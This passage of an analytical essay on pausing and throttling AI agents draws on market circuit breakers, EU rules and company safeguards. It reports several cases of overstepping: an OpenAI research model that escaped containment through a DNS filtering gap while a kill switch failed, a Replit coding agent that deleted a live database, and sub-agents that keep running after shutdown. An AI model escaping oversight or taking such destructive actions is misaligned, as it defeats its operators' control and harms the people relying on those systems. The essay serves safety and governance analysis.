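In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents trade services with one another in a controlled market largely separate from the real economy. They worry that a group of agents could do harm that nobody would have predicted from looking at each agent alone. Their circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. A small anomaly might only raise transaction costs or limit how many requests certain agents can send,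 while a large one would pause all non-essential activity.

Full activity would resume only after the anomaly had been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. This is closer to what a supervisor needs than the US single-stock halt, which a timer and an auction can end while a faulty program is still running. But if people do the analysis, too many anomalies could need their attention at once, as too many shares did at the New York Stock Exchange in August 2015. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that agents may interact too often for people to verify what they do.

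*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. Suppose thousands of agents shop for energy on behalf of households. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. A delay would slow this cycle and give suppliers and regulators time to respond.

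However, a fixed delay could just postpone the rush. If every agent sees the price cut at 9:00 and has to wait an hour, they all switch at 10:00. The delay would help more if agents could see how many others were waiting to switch, and could then reconsider, as traders can before a reopening auction.

Reid and colleagues also suggest capping each human reviewer's workload. When the work exceeds the cap, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, discusses similar advice from the programmer Mario Zechner, who wants developers to limit their agents' daily code output to what they can review. Zechner argues from experience that small mistakes now pile up faster than anyone notices them. Such a limit reduces the number of changes a reviewer has to check, which a fixed delay does not.

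Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, are more doubtful about human checks. They point out that nobody can review a trade that must happen within a second. Even when they have more time, reviewers tend to accept wrong advice from automated systems, and operators get little practice at the work they must take over when automation fails. Wang and Saxena suggest human approval mainly for irreversible, large or unfamiliar actions, but they leave open how long a reviewer needs, as the SEC did when it settled on 15 minutes for a market-wide halt.

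### Warnings from authorities and the EU's stop requirement

Financial authorities have mostly worried about AI agents doing the same thing at once. Wang and Saxena cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that shared models and data could make firms behave alike. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

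These warnings are about market stability. They support throttles that cover many firms, but they are little evidence of whether one firm's staff can supervise its own agent. On that question, Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure combines two gaps, so it doesn't show how many banks would be unable to stop a model.

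Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond, and one popular design takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. European rules already require firms to be able to cancel a conventional trading program's orders immediately.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, but not share trading or ordinary programming, so many of the agents discussed here fall outside the requirement.

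The article sets no time limit for the stop, but its reference to a safe state is useful because stopping partway can create a new loss, as Citigroup's half-completed trade showed in 2018. A program that books travel would leave its owner with a smaller version of the same problem if it stopped after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel.

### Throttles in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena also tested throttles on simulated AI traders. They showed three language models 108 market snapshots, half of them with an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. One model sold in 77 percent of the cases with the headline and the other two sold every time, almost always their whole position. Wang and Saxena then built a market in which hundreds of agents followed these patterns, each making a decision every four minutes.

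The table shows the average size of the largest price fall with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, one of the models. In the second test, a large sale from outside the group caused a fall about the size of the 2010 flash crash.

| Throttle | Fake headline | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1 percent | 9.2 percent |
| AI agents, no throttle | 9.6 percent | 17.3 percent |
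| US price bands and five-minute halts | 8.2 percent | 12.9 percent |
| Ten-minute freeze on the agents' new orders | 1.1 percent | 9.2 percent |

The US rule never halted trading after the headline. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average price at the centre of the band fell along with the market. The freeze worked better because it responded to an unusually large fall within a single minute.

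Slower agents also did less damage. The outside sale led to a fall of 35.9 percent when they made a decision every minute, 24.6 percent when they did so every two minutes, and 17.3 percent every four minutes. Spreading out their decisions helped too. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 13 percent of runs, rather than in every run. But with 600 agents on varied cycles, the headline caused a fall that large in 97 percent of runs.

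These results are about prices, and the simulation includes no human supervisor. Steadying prices with a freeze is also easier in the simulation than in a real crash, because the freeze stops only the AI agents, while other simulated traders, who always know what the share is worth, continue to buy. In the crash of 6 May 2010, many of the firms that might have bought had paused their own programs. Wang and Saxena did not tell the models about a possible halt when measuring their behaviour, so the simulation can't show whether AI agents would rush to sell before one.

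One of the tests shows that a badly designed automatic stop can cause harm. When Wang and Saxena made each agent sell its shares after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 market shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough for other agents to reach their own limits and sell too. Agents did far less harm when they stopped trading at the limit instead of selling.

### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second stop

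OpenAI has paused some of its AI development twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked its new safeguards to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

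Under the procedures OpenAI announced that month, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. By contrast, after a US market-wide halt, trading resumes when the timer runs out, whether or not anyone understands why prices fell.

The second pause began after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

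OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can stop other research jobs through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the control system itself breaks down.

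The 35 seconds cover only the last step of oversight, stopping the agent. If an alert took the full 30 minutes to arrive and staff took another 30 minutes to judge it, the stop would account for less than 1 percent of the total time. An agent making 200 changes an hour would make about 200 changes before staff decided to stop it, and about two more before it stopped.

The new system is evidence that a company can build a fast stop for a large number of AI jobs, and the September failure is a reason to test it regularly. Neither shows that staff can tell a real problem from a false alarm in half an hour. Measuring that would require a record of the alerts staff dismissed and how many of them later turned out to be real. An 11-day pause is long enough for a careful investigation, but it began after the model had escaped.

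### Comparing markets with other work

Stock exchanges have several advantages when they stop automated traders, but they also face the difficulty that traders compete on speed. The table shows how far these conditions hold for three uses of AI agents.

| Condition in markets | An agent that writes code | An agent that buys supplies | Many agents from different firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared price can trigger a stop | No | Partly | If they use the same marketplace |
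| One operator can stop everyone | Usually, within one company | No, because the seller is separate | Only on a shared platform |
| People can cancel an action | Often | Until the purchase is final | Only if the other firms cooperate |
| Rivals gain from speed | Rarely | When goods are scarce | Often |

An exchange can notice trouble from a share price without knowing the cause, but a coding agent produces no equivalent signal, since a harmful change can pass every test. Its owner has to count events such as deleted files or attempts to reach protected systems. The research on circuit breakers is therefore less useful here than the Knight Capital case, in which a working limit on the firm's own positions would have stopped the program in about a second. The magnet effect is also unlikely, because a coding agent working alone isn't competing with anyone to act first. It might still hurry if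 its training had rewarded it for finishing before a known cut-off, but market studies can't show whether it would.

Total spending is a good trigger for pausing a purchasing agent. Citigroup's mistaken basket suggests that a company should limit its agent's total spending as well as the size of each order. Agents resemble traders most closely when many firms' agents share one marketplace. For example, if a ticket site announces that it will pause sales when 90 percent of the seats have been sold, buyers' agents have a reason to rush as that point approaches.

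A company can usually stop its own coding agent by cutting off the agent's access to its systems. But the agent may have started other agents, and Reid and colleagues describe how these can keep running after the first one stops. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every agent in the chain. A trading firm has the same problem if it blocks a faulty program on one exchange while the program keeps selling on three others.

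Stopping agents is harder when they operate across many companies. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads between platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. The most relevant market evidence comes from partial halts. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010, orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. If one platform slows AI agents, they could similarly move to another with weaker safeguards.

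Mistakes are easier to undo in coding than in trading, because developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. A company can therefore let many changes through and review them afterwards. There are exceptions. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database. A delay is most valuable just before an action like that, which fits Nagaraj and Lee's argument for preventing irreversible harm in advance.

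Purchases are harder to undo because another company acts on them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects a mistake in the limit, lowering it to $10,000 before the agent has bought anything. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it misses the correction and agrees to pay more than $10,000. Checking the limit again before the purchase would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer another chance to cancel.

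When many firms are involved, they need to agree beforehand on which transactions can be cancelled. During the flash crash, some firms stayed out of the market partly because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel. A seller has a similar reason to delay shipping if it fears that an AI agent's order may be reversed.

A coding agent rarely loses a task to a rival by finishing ten minutes later, but a purchasing agent that waits for approval may lose the last hotel room. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks could put careful agents at this kind of disadvantage, and suggest safety certificates that would let their owners charge more. The speed-bump research offers another remedy, which is to change the market's rules so that speed matters less. If a booking site collected requests for a minute and then allocated the rooms without regard to arrival time, an agent that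 spent 20 seconds on a safety check would lose nothing. The details of the rules would matter. Canada's TSX Alpha exchange, for example, gave its fastest market makers an advantage by letting them avoid the delay.

AI companies face the same pressure, because a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up or move ahead. OpenAI's August announcement came days after Anthropic, a rival, argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

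### When a delay does harm

Throttles also reduce useful work. The 20 percent in The Next Web's headline is computing power that OpenAI could have used for research or customers. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the freeze triggered 2.4 times an hour for agents modelled on Google's Gemini, even when nothing was wrong. The freeze, a position cap and a loss limit together cut these agents' trading by more than half, mostly because the cap was so tight that it blocked all new buying. A looser trigger for the freeze reduced the false stops to 1.5 an hour.

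The drawbacks of slowing an agent may be acceptable when a mistake would be expensive and irreversible. They are harder to justify when the agent drafts documents or tests code in an isolated copy of a system, because people can discard a bad result.

In computer security, waiting for a person can increase the harm. Suppose an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a minute, and a defensive agent can block the stolen account within ten seconds. If a person has to approve the block and takes five minutes, the intruder copies about 5,000 more records. In the harm formula used earlier for a faulty trading program, the throttle lengthens the response time without reducing the rate of harm. Tomašev and colleagues account for this by suggesting that some automated safety systems be allowed to stop agents faster than a person could.

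A company could let its defensive agent block an account immediately and have a person review the block afterwards, but require approval before the agent deletes data or shuts down a whole service. A mistaken block might lock out one customer for an hour, but deleted data may be impossible to recover. The number of blocks also needs a limit, because an attacker could make thousands of genuine accounts look suspicious and trick the agent into blocking them.
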